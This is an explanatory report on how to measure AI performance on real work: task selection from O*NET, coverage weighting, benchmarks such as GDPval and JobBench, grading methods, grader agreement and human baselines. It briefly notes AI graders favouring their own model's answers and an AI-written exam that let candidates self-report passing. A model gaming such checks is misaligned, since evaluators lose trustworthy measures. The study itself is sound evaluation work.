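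Claude Opus 4.7, the best model Li and colleagues tested, scored 45.9% on the harder half of JobBench, at a time when leading models scored above 70 on GDPval. Newer models have since overtaken it. The gap between the two tests shows how much a national score could depend on which tests a government adopts. The choice of tasks probably explains only part of the gap, because JobBench also has messier files and strict grading that gives no partial credit within a chain of reasoning.

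Employers usually decide what to automate, so workers' wishes are a poor guide to where AI will displace people, even though they are a good guide to where it would be welcome. A sample of tasks that workers want to give away will tend to omit the ones they most want to keep, which may include those whose loss would hurt them most.

JobBench kept a task only if the agents tried on it could together satisfy more than 90% of its grading rubric. This helps screen out impossible or badly written tasks, but it also biases the sample by removing work that no AI can yet do. A government that wanted a trend line to stay useful for years would need to keep some of that work in the sample.

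### Weighting tasks by their importance to workers

Britain also has the Skills and Employment Surveys, which since 1997 have asked workers to rate the importance of a consistent set of activities in their jobs, from writing short documents to carrying heavy objects. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses 44 of these activities to build an index of AI exposure.

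An "essential" activity has a weight of 1, a "very important" one 0.75, a "fairly important" one 0.5, a "not very important" one 0.25 and an unimportant one 0. The score for a worker's job is:

score = sum of (AI rating × importance) ÷ sum of importance

Suppose a clerk says that writing short documents is essential, handling other people's feelings is fairly important and carrying heavy objects is not very important. If AI's ratings on the three tasks are 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the job scores 0.85 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.49. A simple average would give 0.3, because it would count carrying heavy objects as much as writing.

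In the British index, each AI rating is a language model's estimate of the probability that AI could cut the time an activity takes by at least 25%. Nobody tested an AI system on the activities. But an evaluator could replace the ratings with success rates from direct tests and keep the rest of the formula.

One advantage of this approach is that two people with the same job title can have different scores if they do different work. The weights can also change with each new survey, as jobs change. The main drawback is that the 44 general activities account for only about a third of working hours, by Henseke and colleagues' estimate, ranging from 46% in sales and customer service to 17% among machine operators. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred them from the relationship between people's hours and their importance ratings, without measuring how anyone spent the day.

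### Writing a new list where O*NET is too coarse

For some occupations, even the most specific descriptions in O*NET are too vague to test. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the example of AI research, for which the closest occupation in the database is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed there is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI researcher does would fit that description.

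The group's alternative has more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One task is watching a training run for signs of trouble. The compilers split a task in two whenever they thought AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This is a good rule for any list meant for forecasting, because a task that combines an easy part with a hard one can look unchanged for years while AI takes over the easy part.

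Epoch AI also rated how far current AI systems automated each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (the whole task done with little or no human involvement). It describes the ratings as quite subjective and the list as a first attempt. It also says that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, and a list based on human work would then miss what mattered. For example, an AI system may not need to write a memo summarising its findings if it can share them directly with other systems.

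A government could hardly write such lists for 923 occupations, but it could write them for the few where early warning would be most valuable. It could also link each new task to an O*NET activity so that the results still fit into a national measure.

### How to calculate coverage

Whatever rule an evaluator uses, coverage measures how much of the economy's work the chosen tests represent:

coverage = total weight of tasks with enough test items ÷ total weight of all tasks

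The evaluator has to decide how many test items a task needs before it counts as covered. A model could pass or fail a single item by luck, so requiring only one is a very weak standard. The evaluator also has to choose how to weight the tasks. If every task has a weight of 1, coverage is just the share of tasks with tests, and a form filled in once a year counts as much as work done every afternoon.

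Weighting tasks by working time is better than simply counting them. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) show that the two methods can give very different results. By a common method of counting, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, including keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists. The researchers estimate that these tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time. Tests of these tasks could therefore appear to cover nearly half the occupation without testing massage itself.

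Importance ratings do not solve this problem, because a professor may spend hours on emails that matter little to the job. O*NET asks workers how often they do each task, but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated task times in three steps.

1. They converted O*NET's frequency ratings into an expected number of times per day.
2. They asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer to do once, and repeated this for many pairs.
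3. They solved for durations that respected those rankings and added up to a typical working day.

Rankings alone can leave a task's share of working time very uncertain. If a clerk spends a day writing twelve letters and one report, and the report takes longer than any one letter, the letters could take up almost none of the day or as much as 92% of it. A longer list of tasks gives more rankings, which narrow the range. The researchers also compared their estimates with data from workers in several occupations. The estimates are still less reliable than time diaries would be, but they cover nearly 18,000 tasks, which no time-use survey does.

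To combine occupations, an evaluator can multiply each task's share of working time by either the number of workers or their total wages. The two methods can give quite different results, as in this invented economy with five occupations.

| Occupation | Workers | Average pay | Total wages | Share of working time with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 50,000 | $150,000 | $7.5 billion | 60% |
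| Programmers | 100,000 | $120,000 | $12 billion | 80% |
| Office clerks | 250,000 | $40,000 | $10 billion | 30% |
| Care workers | 350,000 | $30,000 | $10.5 billion | 10% |
| Cleaners | 250,000 | $30,000 | $7.5 billion | 0% |

The tests cover 22% of the economy's work when it is weighted by headcount and 38% when it is weighted by wages. The wage-weighted figure is higher because the tests cover work done by lawyers and programmers, who earn far more than most workers.

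The weights also affect what to test next. Suppose there is enough money to test either the tasks that take up the remaining 40% of lawyers' time or those that take up another 20% of care workers' time. Testing the lawyers' tasks would add about 6 percentage points to coverage by wages but only 2 points by headcount. Testing the care workers' tasks would add about 4 points by wages and 7 by headcount. An evaluator would choose the lawyers' tasks to learn about the value of the work, or the care workers' tasks to learn how many people might need retraining. Headcount seems the better guide for the purposes of the PREPARE Act, but evaluators could publish both figures at almost no extra cost.

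### What existing benchmarks cover

Two groups have mapped current benchmarks onto O*NET. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. They had a language model match a sample of 10,288 tasks to O*NET's categories. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

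By their measure, the benchmarks cover 13 of O*NET's 23 job families (56.5% of work "domains") and 35 of its 41 general activities (85.4% of "skills"). These figures are generous because a category counts as covered once a single example matches it, and one example can match several categories.

The examples, however, are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up only 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. The benchmarks mostly test skills in getting information and working with computers, and rarely test dealing with other people.

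The second map, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* from October 2026, is stricter and counts a task as covered only if at least five benchmark prompts match it. By that standard, 29 benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 task statements. The covered tasks belong to 208 of the 923 occupations, but an occupation is counted even if only one of its tasks is covered.

| Map | What it counts | Items needed | Coverage |
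|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | General work activities | 1 | 85.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Job families | 1 | 56.5% |
| Mercor | Occupations with at least one covered task | 5 | 22.5% |
| Mercor | Working hours | 5 | About 10% |
| Mercor | Task statements | 5 | 4.9% |

Some of the variation between the maps comes from their different benchmarks, but most of it probably comes from the units and the threshold. A government could truthfully announce that its tests covered 85% of work activities when they covered only a tenth of working hours.

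The benchmarks on Mercor's map cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of 62 in education. Mercor also gives figures for nine other job families, including office work and sales. Subtracting all twelve families from the total leaves 382 occupations, of which the benchmarks cover 15. These 382 include jobs in construction, transport, cleaning and food preparation.

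Mercor's figures may be too low. Mercor included only benchmarks that leading models have not yet mastered, so a task can be missing from the map because AI already does it well. It also left out tests in which models only answer questions or give advice, and limited the number of benchmarks for each job family. Mercor warns that its incomplete list biases coverage downwards. The direct tests by Mertens and colleagues cover thousands of text-based task statements, which suggests that broad coverage is possible if evaluators accept short written scenarios.

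Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. It supplies human experts to AI developers, sells evaluation data and runs its own benchmarks, so it benefits if customers believe that much of the economy still needs tests. But the academic study found a similar concentration on computing, and Mercor has published enough about its choices for others to repeat the exercise with a longer list.

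Both maps assume that O*NET's list of work is complete. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) checks this by building new task lists from interviews with workers. The interviews covered 132 people in six occupations and identified 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*. That is about 13 per occupation, while O*NET lists about 20 for a typical one. Some of the 79 may be more detailed descriptions of work that O*NET covers loosely. The interviews also missed some tasks, matching only 75% of those in O*NET, as EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports. An evaluator would do best to combine the two kinds of list, at least for the most important occupations.

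### Why physical, interpersonal and low-paid work is missing

Physical work is missing partly by design. WORKBank and JobBench begin by removing tasks that people cannot do on a computer, and GDPval chose occupations whose work is mostly digital. This is reasonable for testing language models, which cannot do physical tasks such as changing a hospital bed. Testing a robot on that task would require a room, a bed and someone to reset both after every attempt. The Carnegie Mellon and Stanford researchers class only two of the 43 benchmarks in their study as physical.

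Interpersonal work is difficult to test for other reasons. In a test of calming an angry client, a human client will behave differently each time. An evaluator can use a second AI system to play the client, but then the result depends partly on how realistic that system is. Success is also harder to define. A correct refund is easy to check, but a client's decision to stay for another six years may have little to do with one conversation. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers choose tests for convenience, favouring tasks with clear instructions and easily verified results.

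Many low-paid jobs, such as cleaning and care work, are physical or interpersonal, so they are missing for both of these reasons. Money also affects which tasks are tested. Among tasks with high AI exposure, Mercor estimates that those in occupations with larger total wages are more likely to have tests. Existing benchmarks heavily cover lawyers' exposed tasks but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose exposure is similar. The secretaries and clerks work on computers and much of their work should be easy to check, so the most likely explanation is that AI companies expect to earn more by automating lawyers' work. The same bias affects small occupations, such as correspondence clerks, even if their work is ideal for testing.

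These gaps make a national score hard to interpret. In the invented economy, suppose AI succeeds at 70% of the tested work, weighted by headcount. Its success rate across all work could then be anywhere from 15%, if it can do none of the untested work, to 93%, if it can do all of it. The 70% score is right for the whole economy only if AI is as good at untested work, such as cleaning and care, as it is at the tested tasks, which are mostly office work.

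Henseke and colleagues tried a similar calculation with their exposure index. They first assumed that AI could help with none of the work missing from the survey, and then that it could help with all of it. The pessimistic version predicted which workers used AI about as well as the original index did, while the optimistic version was barely better than chance. This is some evidence against assuming that AI can do most untested work, though it comes from ratings of exposure and from workers' AI use in 2023 and 2024.

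Leaving tasks out can distort a trend as well as a single score. If developers focus on the tested tasks, a trend line will exaggerate progress across the rest of the economy's work. It could also miss progress in some areas. If robots learned to clean hotel rooms next year, a score based on computer work would not change, and hotel cleaners would get no warning from it.

Restricting the score to computer work, and labelling it that way, would at least make the claim more accurate. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 task statements that involve computer use, about three in ten of the total. Even if all 924 of Mercor's covered tasks were among them, they would make up only 16%. Evaluators could then add tests for legal secretaries and court clerks without waiting for better robots. When they do, they should report the old and new sets of tests separately for a while, because adding harder tasks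 would lower the national score even if AI had not got worse.

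## Turning a task description into a graded test

After choosing tasks, evaluators have to turn each one into a test that an AI system can attempt and a grader can mark. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals did this by hand, at great expense. Several research groups have since used AI models to write the tests, which is far cheaper but makes the tests less realistic.

### What a one-line task statement leaves out

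One of O*NET's task statements for tax preparers is to compute taxes "owed or overpaid, using adding machines or personal computers", and to complete the forms by following their instructions and the tax tables. To turn this into a test, the evaluator has to add six things. (The client and tax rules in this example are invented.)

1. A scenario. Maria, a warehouse supervisor, wants to know whether she will get a refund for last year, and needs her tax return by tomorrow.
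2. Input files. Her wage statement shows pay of $62,000, from which her employer withheld $6,200 in tax. A bank statement shows $1,500 in interest. The tax table exempts the first $15,000 of income, taxes the next $40,000 at 10% and taxes the rest at 20%.
3. Tools. The model gets a spreadsheet and a program for filling in forms, but no internet access.
4. A required product. The model must hand in the completed return and a short letter to Maria.
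5. A time limit. For an AI system, this might be a cap on the number of steps it can take.
6. A marking scheme. Maria's income is $63,500, of which $48,500 is taxable. She owes $5,700, so she should get $500 back. A model that overlooks the bank interest will arrive at $800.

Any of these choices can make the test easier or harder. The test is mostly arithmetic if the scenario mentions the interest, but the model also has to read carefully if the interest appears only on page nine of a bank statement. Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar change to GDPval, cutting the prompts to 42% of their length by removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

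The set-up around the model also affects its score. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points by prompting it to check its files for errors and bad formatting. Letting models reason for longer also helped. An evaluator who wants a trend line should therefore keep the set-up fixed, or rerun the old models whenever it changes, so that gains from a better prompt aren't mistaken for gains from a better model.

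Marking schemes often omit things that a good professional would notice without being asked. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, built *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work with 50 cases averaging about 36 files each. In one case, a client asks whether to sell her former home in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a valuable tax break, but did not warn her that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. The agent would have received full marks under a marking scheme that covered only her question.

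### How OpenAI built GDPval

GDPval's designers started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, so private detectives appear under retail. Within each sector, they aimed to select the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classed at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with tasks weighted by O*NET's ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency.

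This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes accountants, lawyers and nurses, as well as concierges and recreation workers, but not tax preparers.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from GDP shares or O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design and quantitative trading, so they test those and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores only 12%, so the benchmark should be useful for tracking the most advanced models for some time. But it would be a poor choice for a labour department, which needs to know about the fields where most people work.

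OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) to write tasks, and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. The professionals based their tasks on real work from their jobs. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, which is a human expert's finished work. The deliverable later serves as the standard for judging the AI.

An OpenAI model screened each submission and flagged problems, such as a task that seemed to need only five minutes, though the experts could overrule it. A generalist then checked that the task met the project's rules, and a reviewer from the relevant occupation confirmed that someone else in that occupation could complete it with the files provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer on revisions. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average.

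The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The median task would take a professional about four hours, and the longest 605 hours. OpenAI published five tasks per occupation, or 220 in total, as a "gold" subset and based its main results on them.

Experts rated the tasks 4.4 out of 5 on average for representativeness, but thirty tasks can each be typical of a job and still miss half of it together. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director might think the job is mostly managing activities and equipment rentals, while someone at a city community centre may spend far more time on scheduling and paperwork. The gold tasks involve only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET task statements for their occupations.

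### Blind grading and how to count a tie

Professionals from the relevant occupation graded the gold tasks. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three graders compared each one with the human expert's, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model was about a year's work for one person.

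The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

In the autumn 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's own models had improved from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. Later models have since passed 50%, and the best reached roughly 74%.

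When ties count as successes, a model that equals human experts scores above 50%. If graders call 18% of the comparisons between two equally good workers a tie, each worker wins 41% and scores 59%. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons outright, so it was clearly behind the experts. A score of 74% is above equality unless nearly half the comparisons were ties. A government could keep readers from mistaking 50% for equality by publishing wins, ties and losses separately.

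Another problem with preferences is that they combine very different qualities. The Decoder (2025) points out that PDFs, spreadsheets and other formatted files made up over 80% of GDPval's deliverables, which helped Claude Opus 4.1 because it was good at layout. On plain text, it was still far behind the human experts. Clients care about presentation, so graders were right to consider it, but a win rate doesn't show whether a model lost because of ugly slides or wrong numbers.

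Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. For Maria, a clumsy letter is a much smaller problem than a refund claim that is $300 too high, but either could make a deliverable lose a comparison.

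### Measuring whether graders agree

In 23% of the second ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work to the human's, contradicting the original grader. To measure disagreement like this, Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The formula for agreement is:

agreement = average of (1 − difference between the two graders' scores)

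In this invented example, an expert and an AI grader both mark the same four tax returns. The last column shows how well the AI grader would have done by calling every comparison a tie.

| Tax return | Expert's score | AI grader's score | Agreement | Agreement if the AI grader always chose a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
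| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The AI grader agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, but it could have done equally well without reading anything. A grader that always chooses a tie scores at least 50% on any set of comparisons.

On GDPval, two human experts agreed 70.8% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. The gap is only about five points, but measured from a floor of 50%, the automated grader achieved about three-quarters of the agreement that humans did. (The UK pilot's agreement figures are not comparable with these, because its scale puts chance agreement at zero.)

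Random differences in taste between human graders mostly average out over 1,980 comparisons, but a consistent bias does not. GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. If new models write more and more like the grader, such a bias could make scores rise even if the work does not improve.

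Agreement was also highest for the weakest models, because graders could easily tell their work from a human's. Grading becomes harder as models improve, so a public body should recheck any AI grader against experts with each new generation of models. OpenAI offers its grader as an experimental service and does not consider it reliable enough to replace experts. It excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably, including some that required internet access or a programming language other than Python.

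### Newer versions of GDPval

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the 220 public tasks as a benchmark called GDPval-AA. An AI judge compares pairs of models' deliverables, and the company converts the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The standard formula for the chance that the higher-rated model wins is:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))

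Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 in February as a gap of 150 points, or a 70% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison.

Elo ratings have no ceiling, which is convenient for a trend line, but a rating is meaningful only relative to a reference point. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the benchmark's second version anchors the scale to human professionals' work. Comparing ratings across a change of scale can also be misleading. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1932 in June 2026 and later reset the scale. It now puts Claude Opus 5.5 first on version 2.1 with 1866, and because of the reset, the lower rating is not evidence of a decline.

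In October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its main index of AI capability and kept AA-Briefcase, its own test of 91 private tasks. It likely did so because of contamination, since GDPval's gold tasks had been public for over a year and the company was moving most of its index to private tests or hidden answers. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis rates Claude Sonnet 5.5 highest at 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2, a November release, at 1781. With a 30-point lead, Sonnet 5.5 would be expected to win only about 54% of comparisons with Fable 5.2.

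### Having AI models write the tests

The tax preparer's statement is an example from *Self-building benchmarks*, a working paper by del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) in which AI models write and mark whole exams. Their system prompts a model to produce six things in turn: an overview for the examiner, instructions for the candidate, the test materials, the required answer format, an answer key, and a short marking program. For Maria's case, the model would invent her wage and bank statements, specify where to enter the refund, record $500 as the right answer, and write a program to check the candidate's answer against it.

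The system then runs the answer key through the marking program. If the key scores less than 99%, the model has to rewrite both. This catches an answer key that does not match the program, but not a mistake that appears in both. If the model left out Maria's interest when it wrote the exam, it would record $800 as the right answer, and the exam would pass this check.

Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler limited their exams to tasks that need only text and data and no software tools. That left 149, or about 7%, of the 2,058 core tasks in business, computing and management. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote valid exams for 83% of them, while OpenAI's o3 did so for 16%. One of the rejected exams was supposed to test whether a programmer could fix errors, but it let candidates report whether their own program had passed.

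An exam's difficulty depended heavily on which model wrote it. On the same 13 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 72% on exams written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26% on exams written by o3. Scores also varied widely between similar tasks. The average across all models was 81% for calculating an online merchant's subtotals, taxes and shipping costs, but 13% for calculating the merchant's revenue, sales and expenses. With so few exams per task, this gap may be due more to the exams than to AI's bookkeeping ability.

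The average score rose from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to 66.5% for those released in 2025, but most of the improvement may have come from following the required answer format, which is useful but isn't what most people would mean by progress in financial work. Many older models lost marks for failing to submit their answers in that format. GPT-4o did so almost half the time, often because it explained how to do the exam instead of doing it. On average, about 34% of the 2024 models' submissions were unusable, compared with 5% for the 2025 models. Dividing each average score by the share of usable submissions gives roughly 62% and 70%, a much smaller rise.

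### Tests with software tools

Most office work requires software, so a plain-text exam leaves out much of it. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, matched O*NET tasks with online software tools and had an AI model, Kimi K2.5, write scenarios that combine them. Each scenario has an answer key listing the tools an agent should use and the information it should enter. The researchers produced almost 5,000 scenarios for nine occupations. Writing that many by hand would be very expensive.

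In one scenario, a human resources specialist has to arrange a programming test for an employee, Sarah Chen. The agent must find her in the staff system, check her leave balance, write a question, build the quiz and schedule it. The quiz is meant to verify her competence as a programmer, but it has only one question, and she gets a whole working day to answer it. The scenario gives the agent many tools to use, but few specialists would make such a request.

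An AI judge marked each attempt on whether the agent used the right tools correctly, followed the intended sequence and based its claims on what the tools returned. Kimi K2.5 made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the sequence. It tended to get the overall plan right but make mistakes in the details, which would be a serious weakness in tax work.

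These results should be treated cautiously, because Kimi K2.5 wrote the scenarios, took the tests, simulated the software and, in a second version, played the user who answered the agent's questions. An agent also got no credit for tool use if it called none of the tools in the answer key, so it could fail even if it found another good way to do the job.

### Questions from professional guidance

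*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) reduces the risk of invented answers by starting from documents that professionals are supposed to follow, such as safety rules and licensing guidance. An AI model extracts a short passage and turns it into a question with six possible answers, one of which must follow from the passage, so anyone can check the correct answer against the source. For example, one correct answer is that a vet should keep certain anaesthetic gases from exceeding 2 parts per million over an hour.

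The set has 480 questions for 116 occupations, including physical jobs that GDPval leaves out. Without internet access, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 62.4%. The leading models scored 78% to 80% with web search, which means that many of their errors without it came from not knowing a particular rule.

That is an average of only about four questions per occupation, so GPT-5.4's scores of zero for actuaries and sheet metal workers are weak evidence about either job. Automated checks and human reviewers agreed only about 67% of the time on which questions were good. The biggest limitation is that ORQA tests knowledge of a job's rules, not the ability to do the job. For example, a model could know every deadline in the tax code and still leave out Maria's bank interest.

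### Can cheap tests replace expensive ones?

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) made the broadest attempt, in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. They first searched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for work-related requests, but found at least 50 suitable ones for only 143 of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. To fill the gaps, they had GPT-5-mini play a worker describing how AI could save time on a task, and used the answers to create requests. Another AI check removed requests that were unrealistic or lacked necessary information. An AI judge then compared each model's response with one from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

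Wan and colleagues estimate that their requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with over $500,000 for GDPval's. They wrote tests for 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations and compared how the two benchmarks ranked models within each one. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. If five models kept the same order on both tests, except that the third-best on one came first on the other, the correlation would be 0.7.

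This is a good result for such cheap tests, but a correlation of 0.67 means that their rankings account for only about 45% of the variation in GDPval's rankings. Some of the rest may be noise in GDPval, which has few tasks per occupation. Some probably comes from the difference between answering a request and producing finished work, such as doing legal research and writing a brief. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are of higher quality.

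General ability might also explain much of the agreement. Strong models tend to do well on most benchmarks, so a set of accounting tests could rank models correctly without measuring accounting in particular. Wan and colleagues compared how well their tests and general capability benchmarks predicted GDPval scores. Their tests did at least as well in most cases, though not every difference was statistically significant. But models ranked in much the same order across work activities, which suggests that the tests mostly measure something general.

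A more basic problem for a trend line is that a rank correlation does not depend on the level of the scores. If every model doubled its score on the cheap tests but stayed the same on GDPval, the correlation would not change. Cheap tests could therefore help a government decide which model is best at clerical work without showing how soon any model will be good enough. Wan and colleagues' scores are also relative to o3-mini, so they do not show whether a client could use the answer.

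ORQA's rankings have a higher correlation with GDPval's, at 0.90, but this covers only five models, and one neighbouring pair changed places. Krishnan and colleagues found stronger evidence, a correlation of 0.92 with GDPval-AA across eleven models. But since ORQA is a quiz about professional rules, the close match is another sign that rankings largely reflect general ability.

### Choosing a marking method

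The different ways of marking suit different parts of a job, as Maria's tax return illustrates.

| Method | How it would apply to Maria's return | Cost | Reliability | Work it can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Check that the refund is $500 | Very low | High if the answer key is right | Facts and calculations |
| Executable check | Run a program that inspects every box on the form | High to write, very low to run | High, but may reject good answers that its writer did not expect | Software, forms and records |
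| Rubric | Give points for mentioning the bank interest and explaining the refund | Moderate, since experts must write it | Depends on how specific the points are | Letters, reports and advice |
| Expert preference | Ask a tax preparer which of two returns is better | Over an hour per comparison on GDPval | 71% agreement between experts on GDPval | Almost any finished work |
| AI grader | Have a model apply the rubric or choose between the returns | Low | 66% agreement with experts on GDPval | Work in files that it can open and understand |

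Most evaluators will need to combine grading methods. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes methods in use in October 2026, including automatic tests for programming and an AI model that checks whether a short answer means the same as the correct one. One test of office automation gives no credit to an agent that breaks a safety rule, even if it completes the task. A similar rule seems sensible for tax work, so that a preparer who invents a deduction gets no credit for filling out the forms neatly.

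A model's score also depends on how the rubric's points are combined. GDP.pdf, a test on long documents, gives credit only if the answer satisfies every point. Suppose Maria's return has ten points and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It would average 95% with partial credit but pass only about 60% of the time with all-or-nothing marking. If its chance on each point had been 80% a year earlier, its score would have risen by 15 percentage points with partial credit, or by 49 with all-or-nothing marking. JobBench's strict grading is one reason for its low scores. All-or-nothing marking is closer to what a client needs, since one wrong number makes the whole return wrong, but evaluators should publish both figures.

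A national evaluation should probably grade with exact answers and programs wherever possible, give the rest to an AI grader, and have professionals regrade a random sample. In a round the size of GDPval's, regrading one comparison in ten would take the professionals about 200 hours per model, while grading every comparison would take nearly 2,000. When the evaluators replace the AI grader, they should have the new one grade the old models' saved answers, so that they don't mistake a more lenient grader for progress in AI.

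## Choosing what AI performance is compared with

An AI system's score on a work test means little without another score to compare it with. Suppose a manufacturer needs Spanish translations of its instruction manuals, each about 3,000 words long, and graders give an AI system's translations an average of 76 points out of 100. (All figures in this example are invented.) The table compares that score with six baselines.

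| Baseline | Score | AI's position | What the comparison is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior translator's finished work | 90 | 14 below | Finding out whether AI matches the best people |
| An average translator working as usual | 78 | 2 below | Comparing AI with what clients buy today |
| An average translator without AI | 74 | 2 above | Tracking AI against a fixed human standard |
| An average translator with AI | 84 | 8 below | Finding out whether the translator still adds anything |
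| Last year's best AI system | 60 | 16 above | Measuring AI's progress |
| The lowest score the manufacturer would accept | 70 | 6 above | Deciding whether to use the translation |

The AI's developer could truthfully announce that the AI had overtaken the average unaided translator, while a translators' association correctly replied that its members' usual work was still better.

Existing evaluations use different baselines. GDPval compares AI with experts' finished work, the UK pilot used a control group that worked without AI, and Wan and colleagues scored models against o3-mini, an earlier AI system. An older model is the cheapest baseline because it doesn't require recruiting people.

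Comparing AI with a minimum standard comes closest to an employer's decision, but an average score doesn't show how often AI meets that standard. If every translation scored 76, the manufacturer would accept them all. If half scored 90 and half scored 62, the average would still be 76, but the manufacturer would reject half of them. Evaluators should therefore report the share of answers that meet the standard, as Mertens and colleagues did.

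### How to build a human baseline

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of AI on questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score but not the number of participants. Only one report mentioned a time limit.

Missing details about how people were tested can change the result. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, people answered 67% of questions correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the lower human score and 6 beat the higher one. An evaluator could easily lower a human translator's score in a similar way, by giving her too little time or a vague brief.

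Whom to recruit for comparison depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That would suit a test of general abilities, but not a test of specialized tasks such as translating a manual into Spanish, which most adults can't do. For *GAIN* (2026), which tests when AI systems follow a rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision, researchers wanted ordinary workers. They recruited people aged 23 or older with work experience, and excluded students and full-time homemakers. For the biosecurity benchmark *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and checked their résumés. Specialists can still be unsuited to questions outside their subfield, so for *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results,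 researchers matched each expert to questions in the right subfield.

How many people to recruit depends partly on how the evaluator will combine their scores. GAIN's researchers had seven people judge each scenario. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the baseline. On average, the better of two randomly chosen experts is at the 67th percentile of experts, and the best of five is at the 83rd. This kind of baseline therefore rises when researchers recruit more people, even if the recruits are no more skilled.

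*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) defines "human" performance as the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem. The researchers chose it because online participants' scores often reflected differences in effort, and they wanted to represent an average person who was trying. The aim is reasonable, but the 80th percentile is still a guess at how such a person would score. A national evaluation could avoid the guess by publishing the whole range of human scores.

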